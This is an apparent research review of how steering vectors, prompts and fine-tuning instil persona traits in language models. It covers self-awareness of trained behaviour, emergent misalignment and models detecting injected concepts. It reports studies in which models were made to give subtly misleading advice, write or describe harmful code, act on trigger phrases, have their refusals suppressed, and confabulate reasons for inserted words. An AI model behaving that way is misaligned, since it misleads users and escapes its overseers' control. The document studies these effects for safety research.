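In one example, the user thought vaccines were mostly a way for doctors to make money. The sarcastic steered Llama praised vaccines in capital letters, then joined dozens of words with hyphens until the sentence became incoherent. The trained version congratulated the user on hours of careful fact-checking rather than a few minutes on YouTube. Both replies are recognisably sarcastic, so a classifier could label both correctly, but only the trained version's reply connects the sarcasm to what the user said.

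These figures overstate the general advantage of training over steering. The steering method was fairly simple, and Maiya and colleagues set its strength by trial and error. Vectors trained to imitate prompts can produce traits much more coherently, but nobody has tested them on the same challenges.

### Does a persona that survives have more depth?

Steering has an advantage over prompting in this test that is unrelated to character. A persona prompt and a later instruction to drop the persona are both text that the model has to weigh against each other. A steering vector keeps affecting the model whatever the user says, as do a trained model's changed weights. Repeating the persona prompt after each challenge would make the comparison fairer.

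The Qwen result shows that a steering vector can remain active without sustaining the persona. In the prior-odds account, an instruction to respond naturally is evidence against the persona, and strong evidence can outweigh the vector's constant effect. The hand-chosen vector may have been too weak for Qwen, but a stronger one would probably have damaged the text further, and steered Qwen was already losing 94 per cent of the coherence comparisons.

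The test's instructions also differ in what they require. One is to respond only in a way that "feels most like you". If the persona survives this, it has arguably become the model's default character. Another is to try "VERY HARD" to respond neutrally. A naturally sarcastic person could do that for a few minutes and still be sarcastic by nature. A model that can't has failed to follow an instruction, which may show inflexibility more than depth. Maiya and colleagues average the scores over all eight instructions, so their result doesn't separate a default character from inflexibility.

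The classifier also has only the text to go on. It was trained on replies from all the methods, so it could rely on each persona's typical phrases. It might mistake a vector that kept inserting mentions of rivers and moonlight into every answer for a lasting poetic character. The same concern applies to training, which Maiya and colleagues describe as changing "manner over content". When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused, and so did the sarcastic, poetic and casual versions, each in its own style.

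Their other results suggest that training can change more than style. In one test, a model silently adopts one of two traits, and its choices are used to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving persona. Traits opposed to a persona also ranked lower after training, although the persona's description mentioned only the desired ones. But most of the traits describe ways of talking, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with steering.

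The misaligned persona's scores on multiple-choice tests are stronger evidence. The researchers read the answers from the model's probabilities, so tone couldn't affect them. Llama's accuracy fell from 59.2 to 41.9 per cent on science questions and from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent on a broad test of knowledge. The loving persona lowered accuracy by about 2 points at most. The misaligned persona's description encourages subtly misleading advice, and many of its training examples contained wrong answers. The model may therefore have scored low because it tended to mislead, or because it had learned some falsehoods and repeated them. In Qwen, accuracy on the knowledge test hardly changed.

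### Standing by a persona's beliefs

Under pressure, a model can keep a character's voice while giving up the character's opinions, so testing a persona's beliefs can separate manner from content. Sturgeon and colleagues used two such tests. In the first, the model's previous message asserts something the persona would have believed, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." An LLM judge checks whether the model stands by the claim. In the second, the model answers a new question whose answer depends on the claim, and the judge checks whether it reasons from what it said before.

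The comparison covered two kinds of training. One was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 questions and answers in character. The other was the method of Maiya and colleagues, using a description of each historical figure's voice and worldview.

| Training | Stands by the claim: Llama 3.3 70B | Stands by the claim: Qwen3 8B | Reasons from it: Llama 3.3 70B | Reasons from it: Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
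| 300 in-character answers | 14.2% | 17.3% | 34.5% | 26.4% |
| Character training | 62.3% | 41.6% | 70.1% | 53.8% |

The fine-tuned models sounded like their personas. Llama gave the correct identity in 98.4 per cent of replies, and its answers to open-ended questions seemed more in character than those of the prompted model. Yet it usually withdrew the persona's false beliefs at the first objection. In a sample conversation from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model playing Darwin asserts that the aether carries light. When the user questions this, it answers, "I confess I am no physicist", and says that it should not have spoken with such certainty. The model still sounds Victorian after giving up the belief, so a classifier that tested for Darwin's manner would have counted this as a success.

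Character training did much better, and stubbornness explains only part of the improvement. The character-trained Llama defended falsehoods 62.3 per cent of the time when the persona would have believed them, but only 13.5 per cent of the time when the persona would have rejected them. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Training therefore changed the content of the model's answers, although the judge assessed statements rather than actions.

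During these tests, however, both kinds of trained model also had a prompt telling them who they were. The results therefore show what training adds to a persona prompt, but not whether a character-trained Darwin would defend the aether without one.

The truth probes gave a similar ranking. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05 in Llama, and character training raised them by about 0.12. Among models fine-tuned on in-character answers, probe scores also partly predicted which claims a model would defend. Models defended statements scoring one standard deviation below the mean roughly 7 per cent of the time, and those scoring one standard deviation above it 27 per cent of the time. But Ghosh found that removing the truth directions barely affected the answers of LoRA-trained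 personas, much as with prompted ones. The shift in probe scores may therefore accompany a deeper change without causing it. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes might partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

They did not test steering. A researcher could build a vector for each historical figure, apply it throughout the conversation, and ask the same questions. If Bas and Novak are right that vectors bring out traits more easily than facts, a steered Darwin might keep his voice but lose his belief in the aether, as the fine-tuned one did. A fairer comparison would also test a value. Researchers could make a model altruistic by steering, prompting or training, give each version a reason to keep all the money in a dictator game, and compare how much each gives away.

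The largest change in the truth probes came from training that wasn't meant to create a character. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow harmful task. In Llama, false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way towards "true". Across a wider set of false claims, the model stood by 56 per cent when challenged and reasoned from 82 per cent. These claims differed from those in the historical tests, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Ordinary persona training with the same number of examples had a smaller effect, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary persona training selects a character the model can already play, while the harmful training changes part of the worldview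 its characters share.

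## Does fine-tuning instil traits by adding a vector too?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and steering doesn't, but the two methods can produce identical models. In many models, part of a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed list of numbers b, known as a bias:

output = Wz + b

Steering that adds αv to this output gives Wz + b + αv. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that replacing b with b + αv and saving the new weights gives the same result. The saved model and the steered one do the same arithmetic, so they would score the same on every test of character.

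The equivalence holds only for a vector added at every token with the same strength. Feature clamping doesn't qualify, because the amount it adds depends on the activations. Adding a constant vector is always equivalent to some change in the weights, but the reverse is usually false, so only experiments can show how closely real training resembles steering. If some trained traits amount to adding a constant vector, then adding a vector isn't enough to make steering shallow.

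LoRA falls between the two. In its smallest form, rank 1, it changes W using two trained vectors, a and u, and contributes this to the output:

(a · z)u

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes this as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. If a · z is 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 on three successive tokens, the LoRA adds nearly the same vector each time. If a · z is 0 on most tokens and 6 on tokens about money, the LoRA acts only on the tokens about money. A LoRA of rank 32 has 32 such pairs of vectors, so it can respond to its input in more complicated ways.

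*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) identifies another difference between fine-tuning and steering. A layer adds an update, F(x), to the incoming stream x. Fine-tuning the layer can change only F(x), whereas steering after the layer acts on the sum x + F(x). The two methods can therefore learn different things when the steering can depend on the activations. In the paper's experiments, training both together worked better than training either alone.

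### Repairing a model that reasons in loops

Training one small model produced a constant vector, although the training was not designed to add one. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to reason in circles until it runs out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of 500 maths problems and got 15.4 per cent right. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) used the model's own correct answers to train the 1,398 of its 873 million weights to which the training signal was most sensitive. Accuracy rose to 42.9 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when the same number of weights were chosen at random.

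Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms in these parts of its layers, but the training found a substitute. Nearly two-thirds of the chosen weights carried the output of four channels in the first three layers, and those channels hardly vary. One of them averages −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Changing one of its outgoing weights by 0.01 therefore adds about −0.027 at every token, whatever the text. For a whole layer, the added vector is

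b = Σ μ_c Δ_c

where μ_c is the average value of channel c and Δ_c is the change in its outgoing weights.

To check this, Syed trained only the outgoing weights of those four channels, worked out the vector that this training implied for each of the three layers, and added the vectors to the original model. On 96 problems, the original model scored 11.5 per cent, the trained one 42.7 per cent and the steered one 45.8 per cent. But the steered model finished fewer answers than the trained one (57 against 69). Syed didn't test whether the other weights in the larger edit work the same way.

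The edit apparently changes the course of the reasoning before the model reaches a stopping point, rather than making the marker that ends the reasoning more likely everywhere, as the obvious lexical explanation would predict. On looping text, the edited model gave that marker a lower average score than the original did, though a higher peak score. Where the edited model stopped, the original would usually have stopped too if it had got that far. A tendency to finish reasoning is hardly a character trait, but the result shows that training can change how a model reasons by means of little more than a constant vector.

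GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had already repaired the same loops in another way. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to improve the small model's maths without training it. Astra edited 0.016 per cent of the weights, and accuracy rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The paper presents this as a model reading and writing weights directly.

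Later in November, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argued that Astra had used activation steering. Astra had written short pairs of texts with and without repetition and used them to find a direction for looping, which is close to the standard recipe for a steering vector. According to Syed, the edit to the chosen weights was

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

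Here u is the looping direction, scaled to length 1. The edit multiplies what these weights originally added along u by 1 − 6 = −5 and changes nothing else. Its strength therefore depends on the input. It is stronger on looping text, where the original weights added 40 to 56 per cent more along u than on finished answers. Syed's vectors and Astra's direction were also nearly perpendicular, so two quite different changes can fix the same simple fault.

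### Models that describe their own training

The case for a vector behind trained traits began when Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose risky options and then asked them about their attitude to risk. The models described themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had trained them to describe themselves. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness. It is a kind of out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model uses what it learned in training to answer a very different sort of question.

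The training questions never labelled an option as risky. One question offered a choice between a meme certain to get 100 likes and one that might get 1,000 or none. The risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B, so the model couldn't succeed by always picking the same letter.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B and examined what the training had added. A LoRA on layer 22 alone worked as well as one on every layer. They recorded its contribution at 20 tokens of a training question about a gamble and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost any two of these 40 contributions had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, which means the LoRA pushed along essentially the same line in both texts.

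That differs slightly from adding a constant vector, because the added vector's length and sign could still vary. More direct evidence is that a constant vector trained from scratch, without any LoRA, produced self-descriptions at least as consistent with the trained behaviour.

The vector can also represent something narrower than risk, such as a single city. In another task, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained the model on distances and directions between known cities and a city identified only by a code such as "City 12345". The fine-tuned model could then name the city and answer other questions about it. A vector added only at the code name had the same effect. A trained vector can apparently bring out facts that the conversation hasn't mentioned, provided they are already in the weights. Bas and Novak doubted that steering could do this.

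### Self-knowledge or a preference for one word

The vectors from the risk experiment also favour particular words. When the researchers projected the vector for safe choices through the output matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", words for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet". A typical self-description question asks the model to say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety. The direct route might be enough to answer it if the vector raises the score of "safety".

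A direct effect on vocabulary can't explain the model's choices as easily as its self-descriptions. A vector that favours cautious words doesn't by itself favour A over B, so later layers have to combine it with what the two options say. The same vector could therefore change decisions through this indirect route and self-descriptions partly through the direct one.

Earlier tests on the same model suggest that its idea of itself had little to do with the result. Researchers reworded ten questions about attitudes to risk to remove the word "you", and the answers shifted about as much as they had for the original questions. Steering also worked at roughly the same layers for choices as for self-descriptions. If the model had learned a fact about itself, mainly its answers about itself should have changed. Nobody reported a similar check for Golden Gate Claude.

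The model could also learn a behaviour without being able to report it. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase and to play safe otherwise. Even a constant vector could produce this conditional behaviour almost perfectly on new questions of the same kind. The vector seems to have worked by changing what the final token attended to, so that the trigger phrase had an effect when present. But on questions about the trigger, both the vector-trained and LoRA-trained models did worse than the original model, so the failure wasn't specific to vectors.

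### One direction is nearly enough

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how small the change could be. They trained one model to make risky economic decisions, one to write insecure code, and one to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model has to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it first. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted how often the answers matched the training.

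| Change to the model | Risky decisions | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| LoRA of rank 1, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the LoRA | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The smallest changes did nearly as well as the largest. The table has no row for the original models, so it doesn't show how much of each score the training produced. Vectors trained on one task and tested on another provide a rough baseline. Vectors for risky decisions scored 18 to 22 per cent on the questions about code, and vectors for insecure code scored about 10 per cent on the questions about risk. Vectors tested on their own task scored much higher, which suggests that training on that task produced a large part of their scores.

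The vectors' cosine similarities were close to zero, and removing the insecure-code direction from a risk vector barely weakened it. If training had given the models a general ability to observe their own behaviour, one would expect the vectors to have more in common. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" instead of developing a unified awareness. A simpler reading is that each vector makes a particular subject or quality prominent, and that quality then appears in the model's answer when somebody asks.

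Make Me Say helps distinguish these readings because the model must not say the target word itself. If a vector made "ring" likely everywhere, the model would lose the game. The vector has to keep the concept of rings active without making the model say the word in conversation. But the model is afterwards asked which word it wants the user to say, and a model with that concept active would answer correctly whether or not it knew anything about its aims.

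All these results pass a limited version of the agreement test, but none of them shows that the self-description depends on the choices.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to selected unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had presumably learned something about the sort of assistant that would give a user insecure code without saying so.

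OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this to particular components of GPT-4o's activations. The most important one, which the researchers called a "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original model with it produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned Qwen model and removed it from others. This suppressed much of the misalignment, even in models fine-tuned on different harmful data, which suggests that different harmful datasets cause misalignment partly through the same direction.

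A single example of harmful code can be enough to find a direction of this kind. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B a request for a web server and the first lines of a program, then used gradient descent to find a vector that made a harmful continuation likely, such as code to delete every file on the computer. Dunefsky found four such vectors, each for a different kind of harmful code. On their own they often made the model refuse to answer, so Dunefsky added a second vector that suppressed refusals, and tested the refusal-suppressing vector alone as a control.

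The model then answered the questions from the original study. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it used a form of "surveil" in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector. The unsteered model and the control never used it. The vectors came from computer code, so the steered answers can't have been repeating words from the training example. An LLM judge also rated the steered answers as much more harmful overall.

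The control, which only suppressed refusals, mattered more on a question about gender roles. The word "nurturing" never appeared in answers without steering, but it appeared in 26 of 100 answers with the control and in 2 to 33 with the harmful-code vectors. Some of what looks like misalignment may therefore come from removing the model's usual caution.

Fine-tuning needed thousands of varied examples to produce emergent misalignment, but a vector needs only one. This is probably because a vector of 5,120 numbers, added in the same way whatever the text, can't memorise much of a code snippet, so it has to use something general that the model already represents, such as malice. Fine-tuning can memorise the snippets instead, unless there are too many of them.

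The vectors were only partly similar, however, with cosine similarities from 0.22 to 0.37, well above chance but far from 1. Strong steering also brought back the original subject, and answers about ruling the world turned into code and talk of hacking. Dunefsky tentatively suggests that under weak steering the model's answer fits both the vector and the question, so only the general idea of doing harm carries over, while under strong steering the vector overrides the question. Hewitt found a vector whose effect depended even more on its strength, and recommends expecting models to interpret interventions in complex ways.

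These experiments come closer than most to the unnamed-trait test, because the questions never mention code. But they measure what a model says it would do as ruler of the world rather than how it acts.

### What the vector leaves out

A vector extracted from a misaligned model doesn't always recover the whole effect of fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the original insecure code, with a LoRA on one layer at a time. A LoRA on layer 21 or 41 produced clear misalignment, while one on layer 51 produced almost none. They then averaged each LoRA's change to the activations and added that average to the original model's activations.

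The steered models did become misaligned in a similar way, expressing contempt for women and enthusiasm for totalitarian rule. But the vectors had to be scaled to 20 to 150 times their original size, and steered models wrote less coherent text than the fine-tuned model when they were equally misaligned. The researchers concluded that their vectors were related to misalignment but did not fully capture it. Since the LoRAs acted on only one layer, the missing part must lie in how their effect on that layer varied with the input. A better extraction method might have recovered more of it.

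*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* built its vectors in much the same way, by running the same prompts through a fine-tuned model and the original, then averaging the difference in activations. Steering at a strength of 1 produced hardly any misalignment, and stronger steering soon made the text incoherent.

In other cases, the average shift works very well at its original size. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied how often Llama 3.1 8B followed a misleading cue in the prompt. The researchers measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on prompts without a cue, then added this shift to the original model. The model then followed the cue 87 to 88 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent, while a random vector of similar size had no effect. They computed the vector from half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Making the vector two or three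 times longer never increased the effect. Following a cue is something the model does, rather than a statement about itself, so this is good evidence that a constant shift can change behaviour.

The researchers got a similar vector without training by putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the prompt. That vector raised the rate to between 53 and 62 per cent. The fine-tuning seems to have made permanent a change that a conversation can produce temporarily.

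Fine-tuning may also resemble steering more when it uses LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on the output of a steered teacher. The students' activations shifted in the direction of the teacher's steering vector, even when that vector was random. With LoRA, the similarity between the shift and the vector rose above 0.5 for every trait within 1,000 training steps. When the researchers trained all the weights, it was only above 0.3, and the students picked up less of each trait. LoRA restricts training to a few directions, so experiments that use it may make fine-tuning look more like steering than it usually is.

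*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* gives another reason to think that weights can hold more than a constant vector. The method fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds the difference to the model. Steering vectors are made in a similar way, but from activations instead of weights. For sycophancy and misalignment, the change in behaviour often carried over to more unfamiliar situations than it did with activation steering before the model's general abilities declined.

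### When explanations follow behaviour

A vector that changes both a model's choices and its self-descriptions may have changed each separately, so their agreement doesn't show that one depends on the other. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two are connected.

They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and recorded whether it changed its answer when they removed the hint. They then trained the model to predict whether it would change its answer. The target predictions came from the original model and stayed fixed, while a penalty discouraged the model from changing its behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat, so some of the explanations it was learning no longer matched what it did.

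Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, and the trained model answers B both times. If the trained model only reproduces what it was taught, its explanation will be that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If its explanation depends on its present behaviour, it will be that nothing would change. When the old and new behaviour differed in this way, the explanation matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The match rate was 82 per cent for a task about flattering users and 63 per cent for one about refusing requests. Guo and colleagues call this link between explanation and present behaviour introspective coupling.

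They also found signs of it inside the model. When they copied activations from one question to another, the changes that most affected the model's answer also most affected its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model.

The coupling depended on the kind of training. It appeared when Guo and colleagues trained all the weights. With LoRA, it was absent at ranks of 32, 64 and 80, appeared at 96 and grew stronger up to 256, the highest rank they tried. The low-rank models' behaviour had also drifted, so their explanations could have reflected that change. Rank isn't the only factor, because the coupling also vanished when they trained all the weights at a low learning rate.

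A rank-1 LoRA can therefore make a model's self-description agree with its choices, but a rank-80 LoRA didn't make a model's explanations follow its behaviour. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Bozoukov and colleagues trained a behaviour and asked for a one-word description, whereas Guo and colleagues trained the explanations themselves and asked for a prediction about a particular question. The second task is much harder, and without training Qwen3-8B got only 14 to 18 per cent of such predictions right. But it better tests whether a self-description comes from the behaviour it describes, and nobody has tried it with a steering vector.

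### Why own-choice vectors changed only the choices

The risk experiments appear to conflict with the results of Kocielnik and colleagues, whose own-choice vectors made models gamble more but barely changed their self-reports. The vectors from fine-tuning changed self-reports as well, even though both kinds of vector came from choices and neither used a description of a risk-taker.

The biggest difference is probably what the choices had in common. The own-choice vectors came from rounds of a single game and may represent a favourable board rather than a taste for risk. The fine-tuning experiments rewarded the risky option across a wide range of situations, so the right answers had little in common besides riskiness. Unlike a vector for a favourable board, a vector for riskiness has an obvious bearing on whether one is a daring person.

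The method of finding the vector matters too. Averaging captures whatever happens to differ between two sets of activations. Gradient descent instead optimizes the vector to produce the desired choices, and it will arrive at a concept that the model can apply everywhere if that is the easiest way to produce them.

The two teams also asked different questions. One asked "Risk or safety?", which names the quality that training had made prominent, while the other used questionnaires that asked for ratings of specific things such as talkativeness and bungee jumping. A vector that makes a model more likely to choose the word "risk" might change its answer to the first question without changing its questionnaire ratings. Fine-tuned models also rate their own appetite for risk higher on a scale from 0 to 100, but that question names risk too.

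These differences don't explain everything. The vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues built from descriptions of risk-takers should have captured riskiness in general, yet they changed only the models' self-reports. If Gemma has a direction that governs both self-reports and choices, it is unclear why descriptions of risk-takers didn't yield one in four other models. The models may differ, or descriptions may yield a direction for talking about risk that is separate from the one for taking risks.

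To narrow this down, researchers could train a vector on the varied choices, then test it in the card game, in a decision about how much insurance to buy, and on the questionnaire about bungee jumping. If all three results changed in the expected direction, there would be much stronger evidence that the vector is a disposition towards risk than there is for any vector either team has reported. If the vector changed only the answers to questions containing the word "risk", the apparent self-awareness would depend more on vocabulary than the term "self-awareness" suggests.

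## Does a steered trait last, and does the model notice it?

Even a vector that gave a model a real taste for risk would work only while someone kept adding it. A steered trait could persist from one task to the next while the vector is on, through a long conversation, or after the researcher switches the vector off.

Most steering experiments measure a single reply or decision with the vector on, so they show little about whether a trait lasts through a long conversation. The nearest comparison is with prompted personas. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that over long dialogues, models showed less knowledge of their persona, matched its style less closely and played it less consistently, and that their answers became more like those of a model with no persona. The decline was steeper in dialogues about a task than in dialogues about the persona.

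A steered persona might last longer than a prompted one, because a prompt makes up less of the text as a conversation grows, while the steering vector keeps the same strength. The steered replies also stay in the conversation as further examples of the trait. The trait may instead become too strong. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that the effect of ordinary steering can amplify from token to token and become unstable.

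### What remains after the vector is off

After a researcher switches the vector off, the text the model has already written remains, and so do stored activations. For each token, every attention head computes a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. The model stores both in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. If a researcher steers at layer 20 for 100 tokens and then stops, the keys and values that later layers stored for those tokens still carry the vector's effect. *KV Cache Steering* uses this deliberately by editing a past token's stored keys and values once, so that later tokens use the edited version.

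Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered four Qwen and OLMo models for only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, then stopped steering but left the text and stored activations in place. In tests of safety, sentiment, politeness and answer format, this brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to the models' general abilities. In one example, a model steered only at the last token of a request for drug-making instructions began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

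Their analysis of a single attention head helps explain how one token can be enough. Adding a vector at strength λ to a set of tokens S has roughly the same effect on the head's output as adding it to one of them, token j, at strength

β = λ(Σ aᵢ)/aⱼ

where aᵢ is the attention that token i receives and the sum covers all the tokens in S. Suppose 128 tokens, each steered at 0.1, receive 60 per cent of the attention between them, and token j receives 5 per cent. Then β is 0.1 × 0.6/0.05, or 1.2. One strong push can replace many weak ones, provided that later tokens keep attending to the place where it happened.

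In the refusal, the word "Sorry" alone could have caused the effect. A single word is less likely to explain the format tests, in which the model solved a maths problem and then had to give its answer in plain text instead of the usual box. The steering ended before the reasoning began, yet it still influenced the last line. However, the reasoning may have contained stylistic hints about the format, and Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments can't separate the effects of the text from those of a lasting internal state.

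In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect steering from its stored activations alone. They added a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed first exchange, then removed the vector before asking the model whether a concept had been injected. The text was the same with and without steering, so any difference in the answers had to come from the stored activations. After the model had read a document explaining how such detection might work, its probability of answering "yes" was 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

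The stored activations also carried some of the content. With the most favourable of 24 prompts, a reading from a layer near the end of the model identified "programming" from a list of nine concepts 99.9 per cent of the time when it had been injected, and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". So a trace of a specific concept can outlast the vector, but the researchers didn't test whether that trace changed any decisions.

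The best evidence on the effect of text alone comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic, copied the opening of its reply into a fresh run without steering, and let the model continue. It said it had made a mistake and started again in only 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. In others, it may have returned to the question without comment, which their judge didn't count. When it did start again, about 95 per cent of the new attempts were better, compared with about half when the vector stayed on. The text could evidently mislead the unsteered model, but the model usually recovered once it changed course.

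None of these experiments tested whether a character trait persists. Researchers could adapt the persistence test by switching off an altruism vector between games, then comparing a run that keeps the stored activations with one that recomputes them from the text. If the model gave more in the run that kept them, the stored activations would account for some of its generosity. The steering would have no effect on a new conversation.

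### How much lasting does a disposition need?

A disposition has to hold across tasks and turns while whatever produces it is in place, but it can end when that basis is removed. A glass stops being fragile when it melts, but it was still fragile before. Similarly, if a steering vector were saved in a model as a bias term, nobody would expect the model to keep its character after someone restored the old weights. Switching off a vector is an easier way to do the same thing.

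Human traits also depend on conditions that sustain them. Someone may be even-tempered only while they take a daily tablet, and we would still call them even-tempered during the years of treatment. We'd be less inclined to say so if the tablet worked for only ten minutes. How long the condition lasts matters, and so does how much disturbance the trait can withstand.

Steering does badly on the second point. A person's body keeps many of the relevant conditions within bounds without outside help, while a steered trait depends on one number in a program. A small increase in that number can make the model produce gibberish. Prompted personas can be similarly precarious. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* notes that several agent programs have lost the system prompt when resuming a session, so the conversation still describes a persona but no longer includes the instruction that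 maintained it.

A steered trait can also be too constant. Claude's natural emotion signals come and go with the situation, and models drift along the Assistant Axis in response to what users say. A vector applied at the same strength at every token is more persistent than either because nothing in the conversation can weaken it.

### Asking a model about injected thoughts

If a steered trait were the model's own, one might expect the model to treat it as its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with single concepts, mainly in Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected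 one and what it was about.

A model steered towards bread will probably mention bread, and could then work out from its own words that something was wrong. A trial therefore counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought.

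The vectors produced no extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so they didn't simply make "yes" more likely. To test whether the model claimed a detection so that it could talk about the concept, Lindsey allowed it to discuss any concept it liked after answering no. The success rate was still 18 per cent.

The model did not always detect the injection. With a vector for "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With "amphitheaters" added at a later layer, it began to deny any injection, wrote "my typical amphitheaters wait, that's odd", and changed its answer, possibly because it had read its own text. Under very strong steering, the concept dominated the model's output, and in one case the model wrote as though it were a person who should eat vegetables.

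Explaining the experiment to the model also helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the particular concept. A steered model would therefore rarely warn the person chatting with it. The more capable Claude models did best in these tests, and current models are much more capable, so the rates may well be higher now.

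### How detection works

A model can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could report an anomaly but often named a common, concrete word such as "apple" instead of the right one. The models also took longer to name the correct concept than to report that something was wrong.

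*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects steering, using vectors for 500 concepts. The researchers found a group of learned components, which they call gates, that favour the answer "No" and are most active when nobody is steering the model. An injected vector activates many weaker components, called "evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection. These suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the main gates to their unsteered values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The model relied mostly on other, later layers to name the concept.

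A single "yes" direction does not explain the result. The researchers tested pairs of easily detected concepts, and for 23.3 per cent of them, the difference between the two concepts' vectors triggered a report whether it was added or subtracted. If adding the difference had only pushed the model towards "yes", subtracting it would have pushed the model towards "no".

The ability comes from training done after the model has learned to predict text. Before that training, Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40 per cent of cases, whether or not there was one. In a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, training to imitate good responses didn't produce the ability, which appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

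Assistant training also seems to hide much of a model's ability to detect injections. At a moderate strength, Gemma detected 10.8 per cent of them. After the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals, it detected 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training a constant vector to improve detection had a larger effect, raising detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found that, without the explanatory document, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, although a clear signal was present a few layers before the output. A model's denial may therefore reflect what assistants learn to say about themselves more than what it detects.

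### Accepting an inserted word as intended

Lindsey also tested whether a model can mistake added content for its own. He asked Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When he added the "bread" vector to the activations for the earlier sentence, the model was much more likely to say it had intended the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of it.

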